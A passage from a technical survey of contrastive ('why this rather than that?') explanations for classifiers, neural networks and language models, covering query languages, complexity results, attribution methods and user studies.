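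These distinctions assume that P and NP differ, which was still an open question in late November 2026, according to *AI's assault on the impossible* (Axios, 2026). The strength of the assumption also matters. Twyman's *Another AI Breakthrough* describes an AI-generated, computer-checked proof that 3-SAT, a standard NP problem, can be solved much faster than the Exponential Time Hypothesis allows, although the work still grows enormously with the size of the problem. "Hard" therefore means that no polynomial method is known or expected, not that every added feature must double the work.

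Arenas and colleagues proved that for every level of the polynomial hierarchy, some fixed FOIL query is at least as hard to evaluate as any problem at that level, even when the model is a decision tree. FOIL therefore requires too much computation for a general tool, and it is also too weak to define a smallest explanation.

### EXPLAINER and Opt-FOIL

Their replacement, EXPLAINER, adds a relation for counting and restricts how users can combine "there exists" and "for all". It has three layers.

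- Atomic formulas describe partial instances without referring to the model. They use ⊆ and a new relation, *x* ⪯ *y*, which means that *y* gives values to at least as many features as *x* does. A program can check any fixed formula of this kind in polynomial time.
- Quantified formulas can also use AllPos and AllNeg, and can start with "there exists a partial instance". They can use "for all" only over single feature values, of which there are at most two per feature. Checking such a formula is in NP.
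- Full EXPLAINER formulas combine quantified ones with "and", "or" and "not". This permits "there is no smaller explanation", but not the long alternations that make FOIL expensive. Checking a fixed formula takes a fixed number of solver calls.

The complexity results for the last two layers apply when AllPos and AllNeg are easy to check. Both are easy to check for a decision tree, because a program can follow every branch that a partial instance leaves open and check the leaf labels. They are also easy to check for some kinds of logical circuit. For a model written as a list of clauses that must all hold, AllPos is easy to check but AllNeg is not. Users can still search such a model for the nearest input with a different output, since that query doesn't need AllNeg.

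Checking a proposed explanation can be much easier than finding one. Arenas and colleagues give an EXPLAINER formula for which no polynomial number of solver calls can find an answer, unless the hierarchy collapses to a low level. For finding explanations, they therefore define a smaller language, Opt-FOIL, in which every query has the form

min[φ(*x*), ρ(*y*, *z*)].

Here φ is a quantified formula that the answer must satisfy. The atomic formula ρ defines a preference order, where ρ(*y*, *z*) means that *y* is better than *z*. An answer is any *x* that satisfies φ, provided no other candidate that satisfies φ is better. Explanation selection takes this form, with partial instances as the candidates, the question and constraints in φ, and the preference order in ρ. REASONX's algebra also separates constraints from a quantity to minimise, but works with linear inequalities.

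For the couple *u* = (1, 1, 0, 0), we can ask "why refused rather than approved?" with the query

min[*x* ⊆ *u* ∧ ¬AllNeg(*x*), *z* ⊂ *y*].

The formula requires *x* to keep some of the couple's values and to have gaps that can be filled so that the loan is approved. The order *z* ⊂ *y* prefers lists that keep more values. The answers are (1, 1, ⊥, 0) and (1, 1, 0, ⊥), and the gap in each, one partner's age, is a CXp. If we replace ⊂ with its counting version, ≺, the query returns a smallest CXp.

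We can add background constraints through φ. For example, to keep the first partner's age fixed, we set *v* = (⊥, ⊥, 0, ⊥) and require *v* ⊆ *x*, which leaves only (1, 1, 0, ⊥). If both ages must stay fixed, no list qualifies and the reply is "No". Similarly, a user who has already heard one explanation can ask for another that doesn't contain it, which is the only way Opt-FOIL represents what she knows.

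Whether a condition goes into φ or ρ affects which explanations a query can return. Arenas and colleagues show how to define an order that disregards a feature such as gender when comparing explanations. But this order ranks an AXp with gender and the same AXp without it equally, so the query may return either. Keeping gender out of the explanation requires excluding it in φ.

To answer an Opt-FOIL query, a program proceeds as follows:

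1. Call the solver to find out whether any *x* satisfies φ, and reply "No" if none does.
2. Build one such *x*, feature by feature, with at most two calls for each feature.
3. Call the solver again to find out whether a better candidate exists.
4. If so, build that candidate and repeat step 3. Otherwise, return the current one.

The number of improvements grows at most polynomially with the number of features, *n*. If the order has no parameters, such as a particular feature to disregard, it treats all features alike, so it can't rank one list above another with the same numbers of 1s, 0s and gaps. The program therefore goes through at most (*n* + 1)² lists, or 441 for 20 features. Orders with parameters have a larger polynomial bound. A typical SAT solver also returns the example it found, so a real program could skip most of the calls in step 2.

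The 2026 results are theoretical. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2023) presents an earlier version of the language and an incomplete implementation that scales to trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features.

### More than two classes

When a model has two outputs, the only possible foil is the other output, so Opt-FOIL queries cannot directly express the question of why an input is a bee "rather than a fly". Arenas and colleagues leave models with several classes to future work.

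If a user recoded the outputs as "fly" and "not fly", as in the duality for named foils, the query above would find changes that turn the bee into a fly. However, the recoded model no longer contains the label "bee", so the program couldn't check whether the cited features are also a reason for that label. A single query must include both labels to give a reason for each.

This would take two predicates for each class, one true when every way of filling the gaps gives that label and one true when none does. Two-class models need only two predicates in total because "none is positive" is the same as "all are negative". For a decision tree, the new predicates would be as easy to check as the old ones.

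Splitting a feature with more than two values into binary features can inflate the count of changes. If we split the number of legs into "six legs", "eight legs" and so on, with a background constraint that exactly one is true, a change from six legs to eight alters two features. Under an order that counts changed features, this would be a larger change than losing the stinger, which alters only one.

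A named foil can also require more computation than "anything else". Suppose a lender adds up points for yes-or-no features and rates each applicant low, medium or high. A program can check whether a low-rated applicant could reach medium *or better* by giving every changeable feature its highest-scoring value. To check whether she could reach *exactly* medium, it must decide whether some combination of points falls within a band. This problem includes subset-sum, which is NP-complete. Solvers can often handle it, but a user who would accept "medium or better" should ask for that.

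### Why the shortest reasons are expensive

For classifiers written in propositional logic, Geibinger and colleagues proved that three of their five problems are complete for the second level, meaning that they belong to it and are as hard as any problem in it. These three are comparing two inputs, comparing two classes, and the minimal separator. The task is to decide whether an answer of at most a given length exists. For the two counterfactual problems, they proved completeness only for versions restricted to plain lists of feature values, and left the general versions open.

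The problem rises to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy when an answer must be as short as possible and also guarantee an output for every value of the features it leaves out. The contrast itself adds less difficulty. Checking whether any input within three changes of the bee gets the label "fly" takes one solver call, because the solver only has to find one such input. With a thousand yes-or-no features, a program could find the nearest fly in about ten calls by repeatedly halving the range of possible distances.

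The counterfactual difference problem is to find the smallest change that turns P into Q. The hardness proof uses an input with some feature values missing, so the change has to produce Q whatever those values are. If the user can supply the missing values, the problem reduces to finding the nearest case of Q, which is much easier.

Another way to save work is to accept an explanation with no superfluous features even if a shorter one exists. Cooper and Marques-Silva analyse greedy procedures that test one feature at a time, like the one that found the CXp for "fly". For 20 features, finding an AXp takes 20 checks. A CXp takes one more, because the program must first check that the output can change at all. The result may depend on the order in which the program tries the features.

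Geibinger and colleagues look for the shortest answers using answer set programming, a form of logic programming that can express second-level problems directly. Their program guesses the three formulas, checks that they imply the right outputs, and prefers shorter ones. The case studies used trees with at most four levels of tests and descriptions with at most seven yes-or-no features. This method may be more powerful than necessary for trees. A program can quickly check whether a plain list of values guarantees a label in a tree, so an ordinary solver should be able to find the shortest plain-list answers in a polynomial number of calls.

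### Models that are easier to explain

Some classifiers are simple enough that the greedy procedure needs no solver. Cooper and Marques-Silva study two-class models that give a positive output when a score exceeds a threshold. To check whether a set of feature values guarantees a positive output, a program fixes those values and finds the lowest score the other features can produce. For a negative output, it finds the highest score. The greedy procedure can therefore explain positive decisions easily if the score is easy to minimise, and negative decisions if it is easy to maximise.

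Linear scores are easy to both minimise and maximise, and so are monotone scores, which never fall when a feature's value rises. A submodular score, in which features have diminishing returns, is easy to minimise but hard to maximise in general. Explaining an approval requires minimising the score, and explaining a refusal requires maximising it. A bank with a submodular score could therefore always explain its approvals efficiently, but not necessarily its refusals, which customers are more likely to question.

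Only some forms of background constraint preserve these results. A constraint is min-closed if, for any two possible records, the record that takes the lower value of each feature is also possible. It is max-closed if the same holds for the higher values. With a monotone score, positive decisions stay easy to explain under min-closed constraints, and negative ones under max-closed constraints. The rule that nobody can have worked for more years than they have lived is both min-closed and max-closed, so both kinds of decision stay easy to explain under it.

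Cooper and Marques-Silva also proved that finding one CXp is tractable for exactly the same families of classifiers as finding one AXp, with or without constraints. So for a two-class model, answering "why not the other output?" is no harder than answering "why this output?" Finding varied explanations is harder. Finding two that differ in at least a given number of features is NP-hard even for a linear classifier with binary features, although the proof relies on a problem that solvers usually handle well.

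Neural networks are more difficult because checking even one guarantee is NP-hard in general. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study additive networks, whose score is a sum of smaller networks that each read only a few features. They look for a smallest sufficient explanation, rather than a contrastive one, meaning the smallest set of feature values that guarantees the output while the other features vary within a small range. If each smaller network reads a single feature, earlier work shows that a program can find such a set with a number of checks that grows only linearly. Refaeli and colleagues proved that the problem returns to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy once the smaller networks can read several features, even if their number has a fixed limit.

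One of the two ways they found around this is to demand a stronger guarantee, which lets a program analyse each part separately. Suppose one part reads features 1 and 2, another reads features 2 and 3, and only feature 2 may vary. When feature 2 is 0, the parts contribute −2 and 3, and when it is 1, they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the output is always positive. The stronger guarantee also requires a positive total when the parts use *different* values of feature 2, which could give −4. This explanation therefore fails to meet the guarantee and would need more features. Every explanation that meets it is correct, but a shorter correct one may exist.

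The other method applies when the features fall into small groups that don't interact with one another. A program can then treat each group as one part and find the smallest possible explanation. Both methods need only a linear number of rounds, in which one solver computes limits on each part's contribution and another chooses the features.

Refaeli and colleagues compared these methods with greedy removal on nine data sets, using networks whose parts read at most two features. The method using small groups gave the shortest explanations on average for all nine data sets and was the fastest for seven. On a home-equity credit data set, its explanations used 21.1% of the features and took about 12 minutes on average, while the better of two greedy methods used 55.2% and took about 50 minutes. The method with the stronger guarantee was the fastest for eight data sets but gave the shortest explanations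 for only four. On a bicycle-rental data set, letting parts read up to four features raised accuracy from 0.916 to 0.930 but made the computation much harder to complete.

The same approach could answer some contrast questions. If a model has an additive score for each class, the difference between its scores for "bee" and "fly" is also a sum of small parts. A program could look for the smallest set of feature values that ensures "bee" scores higher than "fly", provided the features still fall into small groups when the two scores are combined.

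## How are contrast questions answered for neural networks and language models?

Exact solvers usually can't handle large neural networks, so researchers use quantities they can compute by running the network. Some methods search for a changed input and penalise candidates that keep the original output. Others keep the input fixed and explain the difference between the network's scores for the fact and the foil.

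### Pertinent positives and negatives

In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) took the idea for their search from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills probably has flu rather than pneumonia. The missing symptoms matter as much as the present ones, because sputum and chills would change the diagnosis.

A pertinent positive is a small part of a neural network's input that the network would still assign to the same class if everything else were blank. A pertinent negative is a small addition to the input that would change the class. For a handwritten 3, for example, one pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top, which would make the network classify the digit as a 5.

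To find a pertinent negative δ for an input *x* with class P, the program minimises

c·L(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖*x* + δ − AE(*x* + δ)‖₂²

where L(δ) = max{*s*ₚ(*x* + δ) − max over *i* ≠ P of *s*ᵢ(*x* + δ), −κ}.

- *s*ᵢ is the network's score for class *i*. L falls as the best rival class overtakes P, and stops falling once the rival leads by κ.
- The two middle terms keep the addition small and confined to few features.
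- AE is an autoencoder, a network that compresses typical inputs and rebuilds them. It rebuilds unusual inputs badly, so the last term penalises additions that would make the image look unnatural.
- c, β and γ set the weight of each part.

L is therefore a soft contrast constraint, and the autoencoder term is a soft background constraint. The search for a pertinent positive has the same form, but δ is the part of the input the program keeps, and L favors values of δ that stay in class P. In both cases the program improves δ step by step and returns the best version it found that met the class condition, though a better one may exist.

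The user can't choose the foil, because L is satisfied when any other class overtakes P. Dhurandhar and colleagues tested the method on a company's invoices, which a network had classified as low, medium or high risk. One medium-risk invoice could have moved in either direction. High risk was closer, so the program explained why the invoice was not high-risk, which doesn't help someone who expected "low". Artelt and Hammer use a hard constraint that specifies the class, which turns a pertinent negative into an ordinary counterfactual explanation. If a network is too large for that constraint, a developer could keep the soft penalty and replace the best rival's score with the score for Q.

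Dhurandhar and colleagues allow only additions in a pertinent negative, whereas Artelt and Hammer's version also lets features decrease. If only additions are allowed, the question "why fly rather than bee?" has a pertinent negative in the arthropod table, because adding a stinger and two wings to a fly gives a bee. The reverse question, "why bee rather than fly?", has none, because no addition turns a bee into a fly.

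Experts reviewed the explanations for 45 invoices and accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. They accepted 86.6% and 88.2% of the features highlighted by two older methods, LIME and LRP, a difference of only one or two invoices. The experts also judged whether the reasons suited the risk level, which does not show whether the network relied on them.

### Subtracting one score from another

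The last step of most networks is linear. Earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers, the hidden representation *h*. Each class has its own list of weights *w*, and its score is *w*·*h*, the sum of each number in *h* times its weight. Suppose *h* has two entries, one for six legs and one for a stinger.

| Entry | Value | Weight for "bee" | Weight for "fly" | Adds to "bee" | Adds to "fly" | Difference |
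|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six legs | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Stinger | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Score | | | | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The legs contribute six of the eight points for "bee", so they are the main part of an answer to "why bee?" But they contribute just as much to "fly", so an answer to "why bee rather than fly?" leaves them out. If the foil were "spider", with a weight of −3 for six legs, the legs would add 6 to the score for "bee" and subtract 6 from the score for "spider", accounting for 12 points of the difference.

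Networks usually convert scores to probabilities so that the ratio of two probabilities is *e* raised to the difference between the scores. The final choice between "bee" and "fly" therefore depends only on the difference between their scores. If "bee" scores 3 higher than "fly", it is about 20 times as probable, whatever the other classes score.

Jacovi and colleagues use this to remove everything from *h* that doesn't separate the fact from the foil. They take the direction *u* = *w*(fact) − *w*(foil) and project *h* onto it:

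C(*h*) = (*uu*ᵀ / *u*ᵀ*u*) *h*

In the example, *u* is (0, 3), so the projection turns (2, 1) into (0, 1). This removes the information about legs, but the scores still differ by 3.

The entries of a real hidden representation rarely correspond to a clear feature such as a stinger. Jacovi and colleagues therefore also mask words in the input, or remove a whole concept from *h* by deleting every direction from which a linear classifier could detect it. They then measure how much each intervention changes *p*(fact) / (*p*(fact) + *p*(foil)).

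They applied the method to a model that reads a biography and predicts one of 27 professions. Removing gender had the largest effect on predictions of "paralegal" with "attorney" as the foil, scoring 0.804 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The next largest effect, for "professor" rather than "teacher", was 0.225. In the data, 9% of the paralegals and 62% of the attorneys are men. An explanation without a foil might have shown that gender mattered, but the contrast also shows which professions the model uses gender to tell apart.

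In a different task, the most important words in the plain explanation usually matched those for one of the possible foils. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that the plain explanation may have had an unstated foil. Their method of removing concepts deletes only linear information from the last layer, so an earlier layer may still have used a concept even if removing it changes nothing.

### Why this word and not that one?

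A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, which often has tens of thousands. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, point out that a non-contrastive explanation of one token mixes the reasons for its grammar, its meaning and everything else about it.

For example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Non-contrastive methods tend to highlight "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". The important word is "dog" when the contrast is "crying", and "stop" when it is "walking".

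Yin and Neubig adapt three older methods. Let *q*(*t*) be the model's output for the actual token, *q*(*f*) its output for the foil, and *x*ᵢ the list of numbers that represents the *i*-th input token. The gradient *g*ᵢ measures how *q*(*t*) − *q*(*f*) changes when *x*ᵢ changes slightly.

| Method | Importance of token *i* |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm | ‖*g*ᵢ‖₁ |
| Gradient × input | *g*ᵢ · *x*ᵢ |
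| Erasure | The fall in *q*(*t*) minus the fall in *q*(*f*) when *x*ᵢ is set to zero |

For gradient × input and erasure, the result is the token's importance for *t* minus its importance for *f*. A word that supports both equally cancels out, as the legs did. The gradient norm has no sign, so it can't show which of the two outputs a word favours. Erasure measures an actual change but needs a separate run for every input token. Gradients take less computation but only approximate that change.

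To test the methods, Yin and Neubig used sentence pairs in which grammar determines the relevant word. For example, in "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" is why the last word is "themselves" rather than "herself". Across 12 kinds of pair, the contrastive versions generally ranked the relevant word higher than the plain versions did, and the plain versions did not always beat random scores. This shows that the explanations agree with grammar, but an accurate explanation would do poorly on this test if the model chose the right word for a bad reason.

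### Speech and grammatical gender

Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, found a case in which subtracting gives almost the same explanation as using no contrast at all. They studied models that translate spoken English. The English sentence "I was curious" doesn't mark the speaker's gender, but an Italian translation has to use either "curiosa" (feminine) or "curioso" (masculine). They asked which parts of the recording led the model to choose one form rather than the other.

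The program repeatedly silences random parts of the recording and records how the probabilities of the two words change. It has to work with whole words, because the tokens for "professore" could also be the start of "professoressa". Conti and colleagues then compare two scores for each part of the recording, where *p* is a probability before silencing and *p̃* the probability afterwards:

- Difference score: (*p*(*t*) − *p̃*(*t*)) − (*p*(*f*) − *p̃*(*f*))
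- Relative score: *p*(*t*) / (*p*(*t*) + *p*(*f*)) − *p̃*(*t*) / (*p̃*(*t*) + *p̃*(*f*))

An invented example shows why they differ. Suppose "curiosa" has a probability of 0.9 and "curioso" 0.009. Silencing the word "curious" reduces both by two thirds, to 0.3 and 0.003. Silencing a part that reveals the pitch of the voice changes them to 0.6 and 0.3.

| Silenced part | Difference score | Relative score |
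|---|---|---|
| The word "curious" | 0.594 | 0 |
| A cue to pitch | 0.591 | 0.323 |

The difference score is almost the same for the two parts, although only the pitch affects the choice between the two forms. When the foil's initial probability is tiny, it can barely fall, so nearly the whole score comes from the change in the fact's probability.

In the experiment on translation into French, explanations from the difference score had a correlation of 0.93 with non-contrastive ones, while those from the relative score had a correlation of only 0.33. Conti and colleagues then deleted the parts of each recording that a score had ranked highest. After they deleted the top 2% by the difference score, the model produced either form of the word in fewer than 20% of cases. After they deleted the top 20% by the relative score, it still did so in more than 30% of cases. The difference score had mostly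 found the sounds needed to produce the word at all.

Among the words that survived, deleting the top 5% by the relative score switched over 70% of the feminine forms to masculine. The switch from masculine to feminine levelled off at about 30%. Conti and colleagues suggest that the model may use the masculine by default, in which case there is nothing in the recording to delete. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, the answer to "why masculine rather than feminine?" is that a feminine cue was missing. A map of the recording can highlight only sounds that are present, so expressing this answer would require something like a pertinent negative.

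The fault in the difference score comes from subtracting probabilities. The relative score avoids this because it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, and hence on the difference between the raw scores described earlier. Yin and Neubig's formulas also avoid it, because they work with raw scores. However, when the fact is overwhelmingly likely, the relative score changes little even if the odds change a lot. If the odds fall from 10,000:1 to 100:1, it changes by only about 0.01.

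### Tracing the difference inside the model

Researchers now trace these raw score differences, often called logit differences, through a model's layers. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), Tan, Zhang and colleagues use them to study models' mistakes on standard benchmarks. They take the first wrong token as the fact and a token that would have led the model back toward the right answer as the foil. Their method divides the score difference among the numbers in the last layer that produced it, then divides each share among the numbers in the layer before, and so on back to the input.

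In one case, the user asked for a travel itinerary without any commas, but the small model Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma where "and" would have obeyed the instruction. The word "commas" in the prompt should have counted against the comma, and it did in the larger Qwen3-4B but not in Qwen3-0.6B.

Tan and colleagues inspected the results by hand and found a recognisable cause for most of the mistakes in following instructions, using tools and writing code. The most common cause was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant word. Masking about two of the highest-ranked input tokens was enough to make the model stop choosing the wrong token, which is better evidence for the ranking than a plausible-looking map. Many mistakes in mathematics remained unexplained, such as a wrong digit in the result of 1.0175²⁰.

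*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) also splits the score difference, but into learned features instead of input words. In one example, "ask" scored 4.125 points higher than "run", while the feature contributions added up to 4.571, so the split was only approximate. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) measures how changes inside a model affect the gap between the correct answer and its strongest rival, with both tokens fixed beforehand. If the rival were always the current runner-up, as in Dhurandhar and colleagues' penalty, it could change from one measurement to the next.

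A part of the model can contribute to a score without explaining the contrast. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) traces how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to". Parts of the first layer received a lot of credit for "Alice", but just as much on similar prompts that didn't involve the task. Parts that earlier experiments had shown to matter for the task appeared much less often in the traces for those prompts.

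The first layer makes a constant contribution across prompts, like the oxygen present at every launch in the explanation of the *Challenger* disaster. Subtracting another token's score doesn't necessarily remove such contributions, because they may favour one token over another on every prompt. Chen and colleagues needed a second input to detect them, as in a bi-factual question.

### Reasons that a model states in words

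Users can also ask a language model why it rejected an option. The answer will usually be fluent, but it is more generated text and may have nothing to do with how the model chose. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026), Rastogi tests answers that name something the rejected option lacks. For example, if the model says a profile doesn't mention a date of death, the experimenter can add one and ask again.

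In one item, the question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru* from six candidates. Its stated reason for rejecting *The Hole in the Wall* was that the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence to that profile saying that the director died in 2010. The sentence was false, but the model's only stated objection was that the information was missing. With this change, the model chose *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence.

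Any added sentence might have had this effect, so Rastogi also tried an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, and the choice did not change. As a further control, he added each sentence to the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned.

The table compares these edits in three sets of items. Each cell gives the number of items in which only the first edit moved the choice to the edited candidate, followed by the number in which only the second edit did. An asterisk marks results that remain statistically significant after correction for all 12 comparisons.

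| Models and options | Named fact v. irrelevant sentence, at the rejected candidate | Named fact v. irrelevant sentence, at an unmentioned candidate | Irrelevant sentence, at the rejected v. an unmentioned candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, four options | 25 v. 7* | 17 v. 6 | 19 v. 9 |
| The same three models, six options | 32 v. 15 | 22 v. 5* | 36 v. 9* |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-14B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, four options | 10 v. 6 | 13 v. 4 | 11 v. 9 |

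The 25 to 7 result is the best evidence that stated reasons matter. Rastogi recalculated it leaving out one model at a time, and it stayed significant without Llama (p = 0.012), Mistral (p = 0.007) or Qwen (p = 0.035). But it comes from about 380 items, so the named fact made the difference in fewer than one in ten. The 22 to 5 result depends on Mistral, and p rises to 0.30 when that model is left out. In an earlier run, Qwen alone accounted for 77.8% of the effect at the rejected candidate. The second group of models, all related to Qwen, showed no significant effects, though it had fewer items.

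In the strongest result, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence to one of six candidates. The choice changed more often when the sentence was added to the rejected candidate than to an unmentioned one, so this effect does not depend on the reason's content. The rejected candidate is often the runner-up, and almost any change may be enough to tip a close decision.

The added facts also differed from the irrelevant sentences in how naturally they fitted the text. In the third of items where the two fitted most similarly, the main effect shrank from an odds ratio of 3.57 to 2.00 and was no longer significant. An early version of the program that read the models' answers recorded the option a model had just rejected as the model's choice in 17.1% of the responses Rastogi could check, and would have produced six significant results instead of four.

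A switch shows that the model is sensitive to the named fact when it chooses again. It doesn't show that the fact's absence caused the original rejection, because the second choice is a new decision and the prompt doesn't include the first one. The lack of a switch doesn't prove that the reason was false either, because the candidate may lack several things and supplying one of them may not be enough.

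A simpler check, with a clearer result, showed that in about 32% of the specific rejections, the profile already contained what the model's output listed as missing. These reasons are wrong about the input, regardless of how the model produced them.

### When the foil is a kind of answer

When someone asks why a chatbot refused a request rather than helping, "helping" could mean any of thousands of replies, but most of the methods above need a single token or class. Tan and colleagues found suitable pairs of tokens for only 17.0% to 40.7% of the mistakes, depending on the benchmark, or roughly 200 of 926 overall. Their standard was strict, since replacing the wrong token had to lead to a correct answer. They suggest comparing phrases or whole reasoning steps in future work, because some mistakes build up gradually.

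The foil can be a set of words instead of a single word. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), which studies moral judgements, adds up the probabilities of "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes", does the same for their opposites, and takes the difference between the logarithms of the two sums. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) instead subtracts the average score of a set of inanimate words from the average score of a set of animate words.

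When a question contrasts the fact with a set of foil words, summing the foils' probabilities and averaging their scores encode different questions. The sum is large if any word in the set is likely, while the average gives every word the same weight, including words that make no sense in the sentence. If two foils score 5 and −5, a fact that scores 3 is above their average of 0 but below the higher-scoring foil.

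A question about a set of foils may also have no single answer. Yin and Neubig took common words as facts, compared each with 10,000 possible foils, and grouped the foils by which input words mattered. For the fact "he", the words "she", "her", "herself" and "hers" fell into one group, so "why 'he' rather than a feminine pronoun?" has a fairly uniform answer. For the fact "black", other colours formed one group and words such as "Asian", "Chinese" and "English" formed another, so "why 'black' rather than some other adjective?" needs at least two answers.

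Sometimes the thing to be explained is inside the model rather than in its output. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, give the example of a model that is given a report quoting a toxic message and continues with the harmless word "removed". Tracing the score of "removed" doesn't explain how the model detected that the message was toxic, so they trace the score of a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in the model's hidden representation.

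In Gemma-2-2B, deleting the features that mattered only to the toxicity probe reduced the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Deleting the features that mattered only to the next token changed that token every time and barely changed the probe's score. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where deleting the probe's features changed the token in 25% of cases.

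Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, come closest to a foil that is a whole reply. Their program looks for the smallest edit to a prompt *x*₀ that produces a sufficiently different response:

minimise *d*(*x*₀, *x*) subject to *g*(*x*₀, LLM(*x*₀), LLM(*x*)) ≥ δ

Here *d* counts the edits, LLM(*x*) is the model's response to the edited prompt, δ is a threshold, and *g* is any score meaningful to the user, such as how strongly the new response contradicts the old one or how much less helpful it is. In one example, a chatbot avoided a question about the worst part of its job but gave an informative answer when the program changed "worst" to "most important".

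The program masks parts of the prompt, uses another language model to fill the gaps naturally, and scores the responses. It needs no access to the model's inner workings. The user has to supply *g*, and the score often comes from yet another model, whose errors change what counts as the foil.

The formula contains a hard constraint, but the program can't enforce it. To limit costs, Luss and colleagues cap the number of calls to the model. If the program reaches the cap, it returns the best prompt it has found, even if the response falls short of δ.

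## Do contrastive explanations help the people who receive them?

An explanation can answer a contrast question correctly and still be of no use to the person who reads it. Studies of whether people benefit often run together four outcomes:

- Preference: whether people like the explanation, or feel better about the decision after reading it.
- Understanding: whether they can tell what the system did and why, or predict what it will do next.
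- Appropriate reliance: whether they accept the system's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.
- Later skill: how well they do the task afterwards without the system.

These outcomes can conflict. A fluent argument for a wrong answer may please its readers and also lead them to accept the answer.

### Preference

If contrast makes explanations shorter and more relevant, people should prefer contrastive ones. Winikoff (2026) tested this in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, using belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, programs that choose actions based on stored goals and beliefs. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including the goal of getting kitchen coffee and a preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee. The answer to "why your own card instead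 of a colleague's?" has two parts, that the agent's own card was available and that it prefers to use that one.

Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal structures and compared full and contrastive explanations for every action and every valid foil. Contrast shortened explanations most when the full explanation was long. Once full explanations had more than about ten parts, the median length of the contrastive ones stopped growing.

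People did not consistently prefer the shorter, contrastive explanations. Winikoff showed 104 people three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone, with full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. When everyone compared the two kinds side by side at the end, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in another two, and had no significant preference in the other two. The groups that had seen explanations also gave the two kinds similar ratings for quality and level of detail.

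Winikoff chose the foils, which may account for some of this. In one scenario where people preferred the full explanation, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation is "I did this because I have a spatula." The foil was tossing the pancake, but the explanation didn't mention it. Anyone wondering why the robot flipped the pancake now rather than later needed to know that the first side was ready, but the program had filtered that out.

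In the other such scenario, a drone with a low battery flies towards a charging station. According to the contrastive explanation, the drone did this instead of charging because it wasn't at the station. This time the foil is explicit, but it's hard to imagine anyone asking why the drone didn't charge, and the explanation leaves out the low battery.

In *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023) studied people who had reason to complain about a decision that a program made for a whole group, such as whose belongings go into a shared store. If Alice asks why her bed was left out, their tool requires that it be included and compares the resulting solution with the original, as Sarwar's planning method does. The tool might report that Bob's bed would have to be removed, and that he values his at 4 points while she values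 hers at 2.

The researchers showed 207 computer science students decisions that were deliberately bad for them. One group read only how much worse the alternative would be overall. Another read who would gain, who would lose, and what. A third group read a placebo explanation, "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated."

| Storage task, ratings from 1 to 5 | Satisfaction with the decision | Desire to complain |
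|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | 1.52 | 4.32 |
| After the placebo | 1.58 | 4.11 |
| After the overall difference | 2.20 | 3.79 |
| After the detailed differences | 2.77 | 2.97 |

Satisfaction was about 1.3 standard deviations higher with the detailed explanation than with the placebo. Contrastive explanations also scored higher than the placebo when the program assigned tasks, seated wedding guests or planned vehicle routes, but average satisfaction stayed below the middle of the scale for all four problems. For seating and routes, students were significantly more satisfied with the detailed explanation than with the brief one.

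In a second study, with 40 students and graduates, Zehtabi and colleagues compared their detailed contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones. In the storage task, the contrastive explanations reduced the desire to complain significantly more, to 3.05 compared with 3.81 for the counterfactual ones. In the seating task, the two kinds did about equally well (2.59 and 2.60).

Fewer complaints are good for whoever runs the system, but not necessarily for the person complaining. The decisions in these studies were the best available for the group, so the experiments don't show whether the same explanations would also discourage justified complaints.

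### Understanding

Winikoff asked participants how well they understood the system, but did not test their understanding. Those who had read contrastive explanations reported significantly better understanding in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.041). Six independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a quarter of the time, so this is very weak evidence.

*Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022) tested understanding in 101 people in the UK. They viewed 24 driving scenarios as sequences of pictures, with captions in which a self-driving car explained its behaviour. Each of four groups saw a different kind of caption. Participants then answered 30 multiple-choice questions about driving scenes without captions and rated the explanations they had read.

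| Caption | Content | Average quiz score, out of 30 | Average rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why not | Why the car didn't do something else | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| Why | Why the car did what it did | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| What | What the car was doing, without reasons | 16.1 | 2.83 |
| What if | What would happen if the car did something | 15.5 | 3.25 |

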